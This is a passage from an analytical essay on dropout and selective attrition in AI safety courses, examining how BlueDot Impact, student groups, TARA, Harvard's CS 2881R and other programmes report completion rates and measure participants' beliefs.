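In November 2022 Woodside wrote that more interviews and a qualitative analysis of attrition were under way. He also planned to survey students in the spring about what they were doing and how the programme had helped. The interviews might have shown whether "other things" ever meant disagreement, and the survey would have measured students' actual work rather than their intentions. The Center for AI Safety doesn't seem to have published results from the interviews or the survey.

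Woodside confirmed in May 2023 that the programme would not run again, and that July the Center's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* described it as discontinued. The analysis estimated that the programme would produce 6.4 quality-adjusted years of research for $330,000, fewer per dollar than a student group or undergraduate research stipends would. The inputs came from surveys of practitioners and the judgement of the Center's staff, and many were first guesses. The inputs included how far the programme would shift participants towards more relevant research, which a follow-up survey could have helped to estimate. One commenter asked which of the critical inputs came from the staff's views and which from evidence the programmes had gathered.

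Paying each of the 41 dropouts $50 to answer the survey given to graduates would have cost $2,050, less than 1% of that budget. If half had replied, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on conversion would have shrunk from 39 percentage points to about 20.

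## BlueDot Impact's courses from 2022 to 2026

EA Cambridge ran its 2021 course again in early 2022 as a course on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that started work that August, has run the course and its successors since then. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it has trained more than 10,000 people, employs 20 and has raised $71 million. The 10,000 includes people who took its biosecurity courses, but BlueDot is almost certainly the largest provider of introductory AI safety courses. For comparison, the organisers of the Better Futures Fellowship count just over 1,000 participants.

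BlueDot Impact doesn't define "trained", and its totals are inconsistent. It lists 400 participants for 2022, but it offered only 342 people a place on that year's alignment course. In a review of 2023, it wrote that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, but its yearly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1,300. Neither total is a reliable count of people who finished.

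BlueDot Impact's courses have become much shorter. In 2024 the alignment course took about twelve weeks, including a project. Today newcomers start with AGI Strategy, which takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. *Technical AI Safety* describes a 30-hour course for people with a technical background, and *Frontier AI Governance* describes a 40-hour course on policy. Participants can take either in six days or six weeks.

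### Where the 2022 intake ended up

The 2022 course received 450 applications, and the organisers made 342 offers. Two years later, BlueDot tried to find out what all 342 people were doing. Staff searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent out an alumni survey in January 2024. They used the CVs, experience and career plans from people's applications as the baseline.

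BlueDot estimates that 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when they got their place, and that 123 were doing so more or less full-time in 2024. BlueDot reports the 123 as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.

Dropout can't bias this percentage the way it biases an end-of-course survey, because the denominator includes people who never showed up and people who quit partway through. The missing share in the formula for bias is therefore zero. Medical researchers likewise count every patient assigned to a drug, including those who stopped taking it.

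Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 342 people finished, and that 90 of the 123 working on AI safety were among them. Counting only finishers would put the share who went into the field at 53%, compared with 36% for everyone and 19% for those who left.

Staff could still have misclassified individuals. BlueDot presumably counted people who had no public profile and ignored the survey as not working on AI safety. If people who dropped out were harder to trace, BlueDot has undercounted how many of them work on AI safety. Staff also had to judge whether a job was motivated by AI safety, and BlueDot doesn't give the rule they used. They may have been generous because they ran the course.

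The larger limitation is that the count measures careers, not beliefs. A civil servant who left the course convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe but returned to her old job would be one of the 219 people BlueDot didn't count. A researcher who doubts the catastrophe but likes studying how neural networks work could be one of the 123. Even if all 123 were convinced, the share of the intake who believed the arguments could be anywhere from 36% to 100%.

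Of the 105 people who had entered the field since the course began, 85 had said in their applications that they hoped to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot thinks the course helped them enter the field sooner and do better work. The other 20, or 6% of everyone offered a place, had shown no such interest and had planned a different career or none at all. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, though it leaves out the word "most" in its conclusion.

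People who arrived already interested accounted for 81% of the growth, which is entry selection. BlueDot did not publish how many of the other 219 had arrived with similar plans. The fewer who had, the more strongly prior interest predicted the outcome. BlueDot also had CVs from the 108 applicants who got no offer. Looking up their later careers would have given a rough comparison, although the reasons for rejecting them might also have affected those careers.

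The follow-up can't link careers to dropout because the organisers did not track attendance in 2022. BlueDot calls all 123 people "graduates", but some may have left the course early. If many did, dropout can't have had much effect on who joined the field.

By March 2026 BlueDot Impact's home page advertised that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". This rate excludes people who dropped out. If half the intake finishes, the rate for the whole intake is 12.5% if no dropouts get such roles, and 25% if they do as well as graduates. Readers therefore can't compare it with the 36% from 2022, which also allowed people two years rather than six months.

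### Attendance and projects in 2023 and 2024

BlueDot wasn't tracking attendance at the start of 2023 either, but by the end of that year it had built a video-call system that recorded who joined each session. The early 2023 figure below is therefore an estimate, and the later ones come from records. Adam Jones of BlueDot published them in his reviews of the two alignment rounds of 2024.

| Share of participants who | Alignment, early 2023 | Pandemics, October 2023 | Alignment, March 2024 | Alignment, June 2024 |
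|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last learning session | 44% (estimate) | 62% | 74% or 71% | 67% |
| Attended the last project session | – | 35% | 39% | – |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | – | – | 15% | 28% |

*Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reported 74% attendance for the March 2024 round, but *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) later gave 71% for the same round. Jones doesn't explain the change.

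Jones (2024) reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 93% of confirmed participants reached the first meeting, an icebreaker. Not all of the other 7% were indifferent, since many wrote to apologise, including someone who had lost their internet connection in a storm. Jones's percentages are all shares of "participants", an undefined term that most likely means people who confirmed their place by sending in the times they were free. The percentages therefore probably exclude people who got an offer but never sent in their availability, whereas the 2022 follow-up counted them.

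The denominator may also have shrunk during the course. In March 2024 BlueDot began automatically removing people who missed two sessions in a row. If 67 out of 100 participants attend the last session, attendance is 67%, but it rises to 79% if the organisers have removed 15 people and no longer count them. Jones doesn't say which denominator he used.

None of the rows is exactly a completion rate. In March 2024 BlueDot gave a certificate to anyone who attended almost all the learning sessions, or who attended most of them and submitted a project of at least moderate quality. Attending the last session was neither necessary nor sufficient to earn one. BlueDot hasn't published how many people qualified.

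The extra week in June, which Jones suspected had lowered attendance, probably explains only part of the fall. In March, attendance fell from 75% to 74% between the last two learning sessions, and at that rate another week would lower it by about one point. The actual fall was four points, or seven if measured from the higher of the two March figures.

In March, 74% of participants attended the last learning session and 36% submitted a project, a gap of 38 percentage points. In June the gap was 17 points. Between the two rounds, BlueDot kept discussion groups together for the project phase, provided templates for proposals and write-ups, showed participants good examples, and had them set weekly goals. It made no comparable change to the case for AI risk. If the added support narrowed the gap that much, most people who dropped out during the March projects probably didn't leave because they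 found the arguments unpersuasive. However, the two intakes may have differed, since BlueDot had also changed its advertising.

BlueDot also ran a pandemics course with a similar format, and people are much less sceptical that pandemics are dangerous than that AI might be. If disbelief in AI risk were the main cause of dropout, the alignment course should have had the higher dropout rate, but in 2024 its rate was lower. The comparison is weak because the pandemics course was a pilot with about 100 people. Still, it suggests that a course can easily lose a third of its intake for reasons other than disbelief in AI risk.

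BlueDot's attendance also looks good for online education. Jones cites completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses, but those are mostly open to anyone, while BlueDot selects its participants and puts them in small groups that expect them to attend.

### How disbanding groups can push people out

BlueDot had a sensible reason to disband the discussion groups that shrank during the June 2024 course, since people also drop out when a shrinking group is left alone. One participant in the March round complained that only two or three people came regularly to their group, and another in June was disappointed as theirs got smaller.

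But disbanding a group is hardest on the people who stayed, who have to find a new time or join strangers halfway through the course. BlueDot matches groups by availability and experience, so the remaining places may be a poor fit on both. In the March round, participants made 1,052 requests to switch groups, and staff had to handle about 160 of them by hand, usually because no available session suited the person. Some of the participants BlueDot interviewed around week 10 of the June round enjoyed the groups they had switched into, but others felt less connected there and were more hesitant to speak.

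Suppose a course has 80 people in ten groups of eight, and 24 leave for their own reasons, including five from each of two groups. The organisers disband those two groups and move the remaining six people to other groups. If three of the six then drop out, dropout rises from 30% to 34%, though none of the three left because they rejected an argument.

These extra losses could bias the survey in the opposite direction from the hypothesis. The six people had kept attending while most of their group left, so they were probably keener than average, and losing them would make the course look less persuasive than it was. But if the people who give up after a move were already wavering, the course would look more persuasive than it was, as the hypothesis predicts. Organisers would need to record who had been in a disbanded group to find out which is happening.

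The best evidence that moving people to new groups lowers attendance comes from the March 2024 project phase, when BlueDot regrouped everyone. Attendance fell from 74% to 54% in one week, after falling by one percentage point the week before. One facilitator reported much higher attrition in the new groups than in the old ones, whose members had formed a bond. Jones called the reshuffle a mistake. Participants also had to start working on their own that week, which may also have contributed to the drop. Attendance understated how many were still involved, because some were doing a project but preferred to work alone or meet their facilitator one to one.

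In June, BlueDot gave one group and its facilitator little warning and no chance to carry on, which Jones thought was probably a mistake. Letting small groups choose whether to continue would have been useful, because organisers could have compared the groups that continued with those they broke up.

Automatic removal also meant that people could drop out without intending to. A bug in the March software removed some people who should have stayed, and BlueDot noticed only late in the course. Confused participants wrote in to ask why they had been emailed that they were off the course. People the software removed correctly rarely complained, which suggests that most had already stopped participating. Even so, the rule permanently removes people who miss two weeks, perhaps because of exams.

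BlueDot Impact's written policy has been gentler than the two-session rule. Under its *Policies* as of November 2025, participants must attend every week and should join another group if they can't make their own. Those who don't may get a written warning, and BlueDot removes people only "in very rare cases", after allowing for illness and emergencies. It's unclear whether BlueDot was still applying the two-session rule in practice.

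### People who finish without accepting the case

Jones looked at whether the June 2024 course gave participants the motivation, skills and knowledge to work on AI safety. He thought it did very well on knowledge but only "okay" on motivation. He wrote that participants commonly didn't grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should be motivated to work on. He based this on interviews with participants, conversations with facilitators and submitted projects, so it mostly describes people who stayed in the course. They could explain the main techniques but had not adopted the belief that motivates the course.

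So people can finish an AI safety course without adopting its central concern, and this was common enough for the organisers to list it as a problem. Jones doesn't say how many did. He describes it as a failure to understand, which could cover both participants who never followed the argument for catastrophic risk and those who followed it but disagreed. Only the second group are unpersuaded finishers in the sense that matters for selective attrition, and a facilitator listening to a discussion might not be able to tell the two groups apart.

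The curriculum was partly responsible. Some facilitators warned that the course might not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough, and Jones agreed. He blamed session 2, "What is AI alignment?", whose readings were the only ones that participants did not rate above 4 out of 5 on average. The June round is therefore limited evidence about later courses. People who doubt that AI could be catastrophic have little reason to quit a course that barely emphasizes that possibility, but more of them might quit if every session emphasized it.

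In BlueDot's interviews during the June round, some participants thought the course focused too much on near-term risks, and an equal number thought it focused too much on long-term ones, which they said sounded like science fiction. Everyone interviewed had completed the learning phase, though the project phase was still under way. Their reasons for staying often had little to do with their beliefs. Most mentioned learning in a group as a motivation, and some had misunderstood what the course was about but continued because they found it interesting.

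BlueDot also invited several dropouts to interviews, which would have been the most useful ones, but none replied. They had no incentive to reply, and a small payment might have helped.

In the March 2024 round, BlueDot sent the end-of-course survey to everyone it had accepted, including those who dropped out early, and followed up with a reminder. The organisers of the 2021 and 2022 programmes had not reported doing this. Jones doesn't report how many people answered or how many of those had dropped out. The two questions he describes were about what participants had found most valuable and what "wasn't great", and neither asked whether they found the case for AI risk convincing.

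The complaints were mostly practical. The most common, in 16% of responses, concerned technical faults on the course website, and 6% wanted more technical content. About 1% thought the course focused too much on careers. Jones doesn't list rejection of the arguments as a theme, although he leaves out the rarest themes. The responses would be fair evidence against selective attrition if many people who left had answered, but if hardly any did, they mainly show what finishers disliked.

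Participants also seem to have agreed with each other a good deal. In one exercise they voted on where they stood on various statements, and the groups that tried each session first agreed so much that BlueDot tested more controversial statements during the week. Doubters may already have left, or participants may have agreed from the start, since BlueDot chose them from over a thousand applicants, many of whom came through referrals. The statements may also have been bland. Comparing the same people's votes on the same statements in the first and last weeks would distinguish these explanations.

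### Five days or five weeks

BlueDot Impact does not appear to have published an attendance or completion figure for any round since June 2024, or any comparison of retention in the five-day and five-week formats. Its 2026 blog posts do not seem to include a review like the ones Jones wrote. It should have the data, since its software has recorded attendance since 2023.

In March 2024, attendance fell from 93% at the icebreaker to 74% seven sessions later, so the course lost about 3% of the remaining people each week. As a rough estimate, if a five-session course lost people at the same rate, about 82% would reach the last session. BlueDot has also moved the project, where losses were heaviest, into a separate course. Together, these changes would raise completion a lot even if the new course persuaded no more people than the old one.

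It's harder to guess how the five-day version affects selective attrition. An unconvinced person on a twelve-week course has many chances to decide that something else matters more, while someone who has cleared a week for an intensive course may stay to the end even if they find the second day unconvincing. I expect this to keep more doubters on the course and so make the final survey more representative of those who started. But few people will clear a week for a subject they doubt is important, so the intensive format may instead deter doubters from applying. Answers collected five days after the first session are also weak evidence of what people will believe a month later.

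The intensive week and the five evenings cover the same material, so BlueDot could compare them directly. People who choose one probably differ from those who choose the other, so BlueDot would need to randomly assign applicants who are willing to do either. If it asked them the same question about AI risk on the application form and after the last session, it could see whether doubters finish more often when the course is short.

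Admission has become stricter. In 2022 the organisers turned down 24% of applicants. In April 2026 BlueDot Impact told prospective applicants that it rejected more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy and about 75% of applicants to the governance course. It looks for people who are "already taking action", such as applying for jobs, building things or talking to people in the field. It asks anyone who hasn't yet thought seriously about the risks of advanced AI to take a two-hour self-paced course first.

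Dropout may distort survey results from AGI Strategy less than it distorted earlier ones, because admission is more selective. Sceptics who lose interest during the two-hour course, or who never apply because the description puts them off, don't appear in any intake. The people admitted are more alike at the start, so those who leave are likely to differ less from those who finish. However, the results apply to a narrower set of people.

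Facilitators may already be collecting some of the missing information about why people stop coming. In August 2026 Chris Strahle, who facilitates for BlueDot Impact, described asking participants who arrive unprepared to reschedule and to message him about what got in the way. He used to let them listen in silence, but they often turned up unprepared again. Participants write these messages while they are still on the course, before any of them drop out and stop answering email. The messages would be even more useful if he also asked what participants thought of the previous week's arguments.

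## Student groups, volunteer-run courses and university classes

BlueDot Impact has paid staff and software that records attendance. Student groups and volunteers run similar courses with less of both, and universities can offer credit towards a degree. These courses differ in how much time they require and what participants lose by leaving, so they also differ in how easily someone who finds the arguments weak can drop out.

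### Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022

In autumn 2022, about 15 Harvard and MIT students turned their reading group into two large organisations, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment. Their main programme was an introductory fellowship adapted from the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. More than 230 people applied and the organisers enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 were still attending near the end of the semester.

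| Programme | Started | Still attending late in the semester |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory fellowship, 13 groups | about 130 | about 60 (46%) |
| Two governance fellowships | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| Science of deep learning reading group, MIT | not published | about 8 |
| Research fellowship with mentors | 20 | not published |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 46% and 93%, but the 15 governance fellows had chosen a narrower subject and may have cared more about it from the start. With so few people, a couple of groups of friends could also account for the gap.

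The organisers reported much higher attrition at MIT than at Harvard. They guessed that the causes were starting too late in the semester, the lack of an office, fewer friends taking part together and a local dislike of reading groups, but they do not mention asking the people who left. Both universities used much the same readings, so the arguments alone can't explain why MIT lost more people.

Participants in the Harvard and MIT version of the course did all the readings during the meetings, over food. It took two hours a week for ten weeks, compared with about three and a half hours a week for the original course. Nobody could fall behind on the readings, which removes one common reason to skip a meeting and then drop out. The organisers thought this worked better than the take-home readings Harvard had used that spring, but they published no attendance figures for the spring groups. More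 than half of the introductory fellows left despite the lighter workload.

Some fellows probably dropped out because the early weeks didn't interest them. The organisers had advertised alignment more as a fascinating technical problem than as a moral cause. Many fellows liked the material on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, best, but it came in weeks 7 and 8, after many people had dropped out. The organisers planned to move technical material earlier.

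One Harvard organiser, advising a new group at another university, saw an advantage in the original order. He wrote that any AI course attracts people who are excited about AI but care little about safety, and that several opening weeks on safety let them leave before the group spends effort teaching them technical skills. If too many people were reaching the end without engaging with safety, he suggested putting more of it at the start. An end-of-course survey would miss people who left because they were uninterested in safety, as well as those who left because they rejected the arguments for it.

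The fellowship's organisers asked participants at the start and again at the end how far they were considering a career in AI safety. The average rose from 4.7 to 7.4, apparently out of 10, and the organisers warned that selection effects probably explained part of the rise. About 45% answered the first survey and 65% the second, with attrition of around 40%, apparently for the Harvard groups alone. If the 65% refers to people who stayed, about 45 of every 100 people who enrolled answered the first survey and 39 answered the second.

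For dropout and non-response to produce the entire rise without anyone's plans changing, the 39 would have had to start at an average of 7.4 and the other 61 at about 3.0, which is a very large gap between people who signed up for the same course. A smaller gap would still distort the result a good deal. If the 39 started at 6.0 and the others at 3.9, the starting average would still be 4.7, but the real rise among the 39 would be 1.4 points, about half the published figure. These calculations treat the people who answered the first survey as typical of everyone who enrolled. Comparing each person's answers to the two surveys would have shown how much of the rise was real.

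### One group of finishers, two completion rates

AIS Collab Germany, a forerunner of today's international AI Safety Collab, published figures for two rounds of its volunteer-run course. In winter 2023 it received 118 applications and confirmed at least 95% of them, but 55 people never came to a session. Weekly attendance among the rest started at about 90% and fell to about 40% by week 8.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
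|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least one session | 63 | 60 |
| Completed | 30 | 38 |
| Completed, as a share of those who attended | 48% | 63% |
| Completed, as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% |
| Answered the end-of-course survey | about 18 | about 8 |

The winter completion rate is 48% of everyone who came at least once, or 25% of everyone who applied. The first figure is more useful to a facilitator judging how well the sessions retain people, and the second to a funder estimating how many finishers a given amount of advertising will produce. For measuring beliefs, the better denominator is everyone the organisers accepted. They accepted nearly all applicants, so that rate is close to 25%.

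The choice also affects how much the course seems to have improved. Between the two rounds, the completion rate rose by 15 points among people who attended and by 21 points among applicants. The rise was larger among applicants because the share of no-shows fell from 47% to 28%.

In summer 2024, attendance fell to about 38% in weeks 6 and 7 and recovered to 48% in the final week. If those percentages refer to the 60 people who attended at least once, about 29 came to the final week, yet 38 completed the course. The organisers don't define completion, but on those figures it can't have required attending the last session. Only two people submitted projects.

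When ENAIS, the network behind AI Safety Collab, recruited local groups for its August 2025 round, the only completion rate it advertised was 63%, which matches the summer 2024 figure excluding no-shows. It also advertised satisfaction of 8.9 out of 10. The only 8.9 in the German figures is the winter score for community feeling, while willingness to recommend the course averaged 7.8 in winter and 7 in summer. ENAIS may have had other data, but if not, the satisfaction score it advertised was the one for community feeling.

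The meaning of "active participant" had also changed by 2025. In earlier German rounds it meant someone who had attended at least once. For spring 2025, AIS Collab Germany reports 372 applicants, 312 accepted and 236 active, where "active" means assigned to a group. It describes the rise in the active share from 73% to 76% as an improvement, but the 2025 figure would include people who were assigned to a group and never attended, whom the 2024 figure would leave out. The same change could make completion seem to fall. If 15% of the people assigned to groups never attended, a 63% completion rate among attenders would become 54% among everyone assigned, which is the rate AI Safety Collab has advertised more recently. The organisers left the spring 2025 completion figure blank, so the new definition is only a possible explanation for the lower rate.

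The surveys had too few respondents to support firm conclusions. About a quarter of respondents in each round planned a career related to AI safety, four or five people in winter and two in summer. Worst-case bounds on this share for the winter applicants run from 4% to 89%.

*AISN #45*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue reviewing 2024, reports 240 participants in the Center's virtual course, without specifying whether that means people admitted or people who attended. The Center doesn't appear to have published how many finished. It also ran spring and summer rounds in 2025, whose best projects it lists in *Featured Projects*. That October, in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson (2025) invited political scientists to join a winter round. The Center doesn't appear to have published attendance, completion or belief figures for any of these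 later rounds.

One project option the Center offered in the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* was to critique claims about AI safety that the participant disagrees with, so a sceptic could earn the certificate by arguing against the course. The Center could still count these critiques among the projects it holds to get a rough minimum for how many people finish unpersuaded on at least some points.

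### What a deposit does

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a 14-week part-time programme in technical AI safety research for people who can already program, so it is a later step than the introductory courses. Unlike the other courses, it required a bond of 150 Australian dollars from each participant and returned 165 dollars to everyone who attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project.

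The organisers chose 21 people from 46 applicants for the first round, held in Sydney and Melbourne in early 2025. Nineteen (90%) completed the programme, and all 19 answered the final survey. Fifteen were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before, and one was less motivated, mainly because the curriculum was hard. Because only two people were missing, the worst-case bounds on the share of all 21 who became more motivated are 71% and 81%, a much narrower range than for ML Safety Scholars.

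The refunded bond was too small to work as a wage. Ten Saturdays from 9:30 to 5:00 come to 75 hours, so the refund was worth about $2.20 an hour, and less if weekday study is counted. Few people would attend for that money if they thought the course was pointless. But people dislike losing money they have already handed over, which may have kept some participants attending late in the course.

A deposit also affects who enrols. Suppose a course offers places to 100 people, of whom 40 are committed and 60 are doubtful. Without a deposit, everyone enrols, and 80% of the committed people and half of the doubtful ones finish, a completion rate of 62%. If the organisers ask for a deposit, all the committed people pay and half the doubtful ones decline, leaving 70 enrolled. If nobody behaves any differently during the course, 32 committed people and 15 doubtful ones finish, and the completion rate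 rises to 67%.

The deposit appears to have improved retention, but it only made doubtful people leave earlier. Their share of finishers fell from 48% to 32%. As with BlueDot's stricter admissions, the end-of-course survey would describe the intake more accurately, but the intake would no longer include many of the people whose reactions the organisers most needed to know.

TARA's organisers didn't report whether anyone turned down a place because of the bond, and they had other reasons to expect good retention, including small in-person groups and a selective intake. They could test the effect of having money at stake by asking everyone for the bond, then refunding it to a random half as soon as the course began. Both halves would have been willing to pay, so any difference in attendance would come from the money at stake. Later rounds have waived the bond for people in financial need. Comparing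 those people with other participants would be easier, but the evidence would be weaker because their circumstances differ.

The choice of denominator also affects outcomes reported after a course ends. *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, a Manifund funding page, set a target of more than half of participants moving into AI safety roles within 12 months. *Zac Broeren's quick takes* later reported that 60% of surveyed 2025 graduates, or 9 of the 15 people tracked, had secured a role or a fellowship within a year. Among all 21 people admitted, the share is 43% if none of the other six succeeded and 71% if they all did, so it's unclear whether TARA met its target, even if a fellowship counts as a role. The programme has since grown to about 75 people accepted across six cities for the first round of 2026, according to *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes* (2026), which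 is enough to measure attrition much more precisely.

### Classes that count towards a degree

Students have a stronger reason to finish a university class than a free course, since they can lose the credit and a good grade if they drop out. A student who finds the arguments for AI risk weak in week 4 will probably still be there in week 12. Classes taken for credit should therefore keep sceptics who would drop out of a free course, and would be a good place to find out what sceptics think at the end.

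The best-documented example is CS 2881R, a graduate-level class that Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught at Harvard in autumn 2025. According to the course page, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), attendance was mandatory at the weekly sessions, which lasted two and three-quarter hours.

Much of the selection for Harvard's first AI safety course happened before the first lecture. Students from Harvard and MIT had to submit "Homework Zero" to apply for a seat (Barak, 2025, *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*). It asked them to replicate a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. The head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that the staff received 274 expressions of interest and ended up with about 70 students, chosen on the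 homework, their interest and their background. Homework Zero presumably deterred people who were only mildly curious.

Few students seem to have left after that. Rinberg's figures imply a class of 69 when he sent his questionnaire, and Harvard FAS (2025), the faculty's official course evaluation, lists 65. The difference could reflect four withdrawals or a different way of counting cross-registered students. Neither source gives the number who withdrew.

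The official response rate was 68% (44 responses), but only 35 students (54%) rated the course overall. Fourteen students ticked a degree requirement as a reason for enrolling. This gave them a reason to stay that was unrelated to AI risk, and free online courses have no such requirement.

An end-of-course survey of a voluntary programme might miss several of these comments. One student who was "not extremely scared" of AI risk hadn't changed research interests but still recommended the class. Another had learned not to fear rapid AI progress and felt cautiously optimistic. The harshest critic thought that the class took the industry's safety work "as gospel" and that publishing recordings of almost every session discouraged controversial discussion. All of them had stayed until the end of the class, or near enough to it to fill in the form. Rinberg, who used ChatGPT to summarise the 21 responses,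 also found that some students felt better informed although their overall stance hadn't changed much.

These are anecdotes, and the Harvard evaluation had no question about the probability or seriousness of an AI catastrophe. The staff don't report asking applicants about either. The class also covered economics, content policy and military uses, so it wasn't an attempt to convince people of catastrophic risk.

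Course credit can greatly affect who responds. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes an AI literacy course at the University of Texas at Austin, in which AI safety was not the main subject. In all, 132 undergraduates signed up for credit and 631 people from the university signed up to audit. Each week the organisers received more than 100 responses from the students and usually 10 to 20 from the auditors. So at least three quarters of the credit students responded, compared with 2% or 3% of the auditors. Some auditors may have watched every lecture and written nothing, and the students may have had to respond for their grade. Even so, a large majority of the responses to any survey of that course would come from people earning credit.

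Requiring attendance removes attrition, but students may still give the answer they think the person grading them wants. *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, an older blog post, describes a teacher whose students rated the impact of AGI as both larger and worse after three class sessions. One commenter asked for control groups, objecting that a competent professor who believed in almost any threat, and required attendance, could make undergraduates more worried about it.

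Other universities teach the subject for credit, but no credit-bearing AI safety class seems to have published withdrawal figures, or measurements of students' beliefs before and after the course, between 2024 and 2026. CeSIA counts about 150 university students a year who use its textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, at institutions including ENS Paris and the University of British Columbia. EffiSciences, a French organisation, taught an accredited course adapted from AGI Safety Fundamentals. It reported reaching 700 students in a year through all its activities, 30 of whom (4%) were already steering their careers towards AI safety. At its ten-day bootcamps, 16 of 36 participants (44%) became highly involved. Neither figure is for the accredited course alone.

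### The price of staying and the price of leaving

| Setting | Time needed to stay | What a leaver gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT groups, 2022 | Two hours a week, reading included | The company |
| AI Safety Collab, Germany | A weekly session and over two hours' preparation | A certificate |
| Center for AI Safety's virtual course | About five hours a week for 13 weeks | A certificate |
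| TARA | A full Saturday and over three hours' study a week | 165 Australian dollars |
| Harvard's CS 2881R | A weekly class and about five and a half hours' work | Credit and a grade |

TARA required the most time and kept 90% of its intake, while the Harvard and MIT fellowship required the least and kept 46%. This doesn't show that a heavier workload makes people stay, because people who couldn't spare their Saturdays never applied to TARA, while someone with a mild interest in AI could easily join a two-hour reading group. A course that is easy to enter and leave will have more doubters in its intake and fewer in its final survey, so selective attrition can distort its results the most.

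### Matching answers from the same people

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the same people's answers before and after a single evening event, a design that courses lack. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at Harvard that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came. On their phones, 129 answered a survey beforehand and 113 answered one afterwards, but only 89 answered both.

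Among those 89, the average estimated probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Dropout between the surveys can't have created this rise, but it could make the rise unrepresentative of the full audience. The share of all 180 attendees who raised their estimate could be anywhere from 16% to 67%. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

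Respondents' initial estimates did not significantly predict whether they changed them. If the same were true of a course, losing people who were sceptical at the start would do little to inflate the average change in views, although it would still raise the average level of concern among those who finished. Familiarity with the subject mattered more. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. So if the people who stay on a course are mostly those who already know the arguments, dropout could make the course look less persuasive than it is.

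The event took about an hour, and 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey did not answer the second. Kestin and Soares left these 40 out of the main analysis and don't report their initial views. Comparing their first answers with those of the other 89 would show whether they had arrived more sceptical, and would require no new data.

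## Whether unpersuaded participants leave more often

A completion rate shows how many people left a course, but not whether they were unpersuaded. None of the programmes described so far appears to have published a comparison of leavers' and finishers' beliefs. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from outside AI safety courses.

### What a direct test would need

To find out whether unpersuaded participants leave more often, organisers would have to ask the same question about AI risk at admission and after every session, then compare participants who left with those who finished and had started with the same views.

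Organisers can detect a large difference in finishing rates with a modest intake. In the earlier hypothetical course, 40% of people arrived concerned, and 80% of them finished, compared with 50% of the rest. With about 70 people, organisers would have a four-in-five chance of finding a gap that size statistically significant. If the finishing rates were 65% and 55%, they would need about 770 people. But that smaller gap would also distort the measured beliefs less, raising the concerned share from 40% of entrants to only 44% of finishers.

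Organisers could adapt questions from the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which AI experts rated nine statements before and after a set reading. The statements included claims that AGI is too far away to worry about and that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Some statements favour AI safety work and others oppose it, so a respondent who agrees with everything isn't counted as persuaded. The survey also separates doubts about whether AGI is feasible from doubts about whether it is a priority. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible may well leave a course sooner than someone who thinks other problems are more urgent.

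Anonymity can make it hard to match one person's answers over time. In 2022, three summer research programmes on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) surveyed their 78 fellows at the start, middle and end. To stay anonymous, each fellow had to recreate the same personal code every time. Fifty answered the final survey, but the organisers could match only 25 of them to an answer from the start. They also discarded four sets of answers because two pairs of fellows had produced identical codes. A course could avoid these problems by emailing each participant a random code and hiding the list of codes from the facilitators.

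Kestin and Soares asked how familiar people were with the subject only in the second survey at the Harvard event, so they could not tell whether the 40 people lost between the two surveys were newcomers or already knew the arguments. A course that wants to study the people who leave has to ask about their background at the beginning.

*Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* describes an online effective altruism course that came close to the right design but had no leavers to study. Yale students ran it with organisers from two other universities and surveyed participants' opinions before and after. All 15 people who started the course finished it, with average attendance of 95%. The only statistically significant change was that more of them strongly agreed that biosecurity deserves more work. This could be chance, because the organisers asked many questions, and at the usual 5% threshold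 about one question in 20 will show a significant change even when opinions haven't changed.

The organisers filled 16 places from 80 applications, and one person turned the place down. They scored applicants on open-mindedness, enthusiasm and "potential receptiveness", and interviewed the top applicants for half an hour or more. So before the first session they had probably screened out most of the people who were likely to drop out.

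They later stopped recommending this process because the scores had not predicted who went on to get involved. That is some evidence against attitudes at entry determining who stays. But when only high scorers get in, the scores vary too little to predict much, although the Yale organisers have said that they rejected few people in some rounds. They also measured later involvement rather than course completion, and someone can finish a course without getting involved afterwards.

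### Why a doubter might leave

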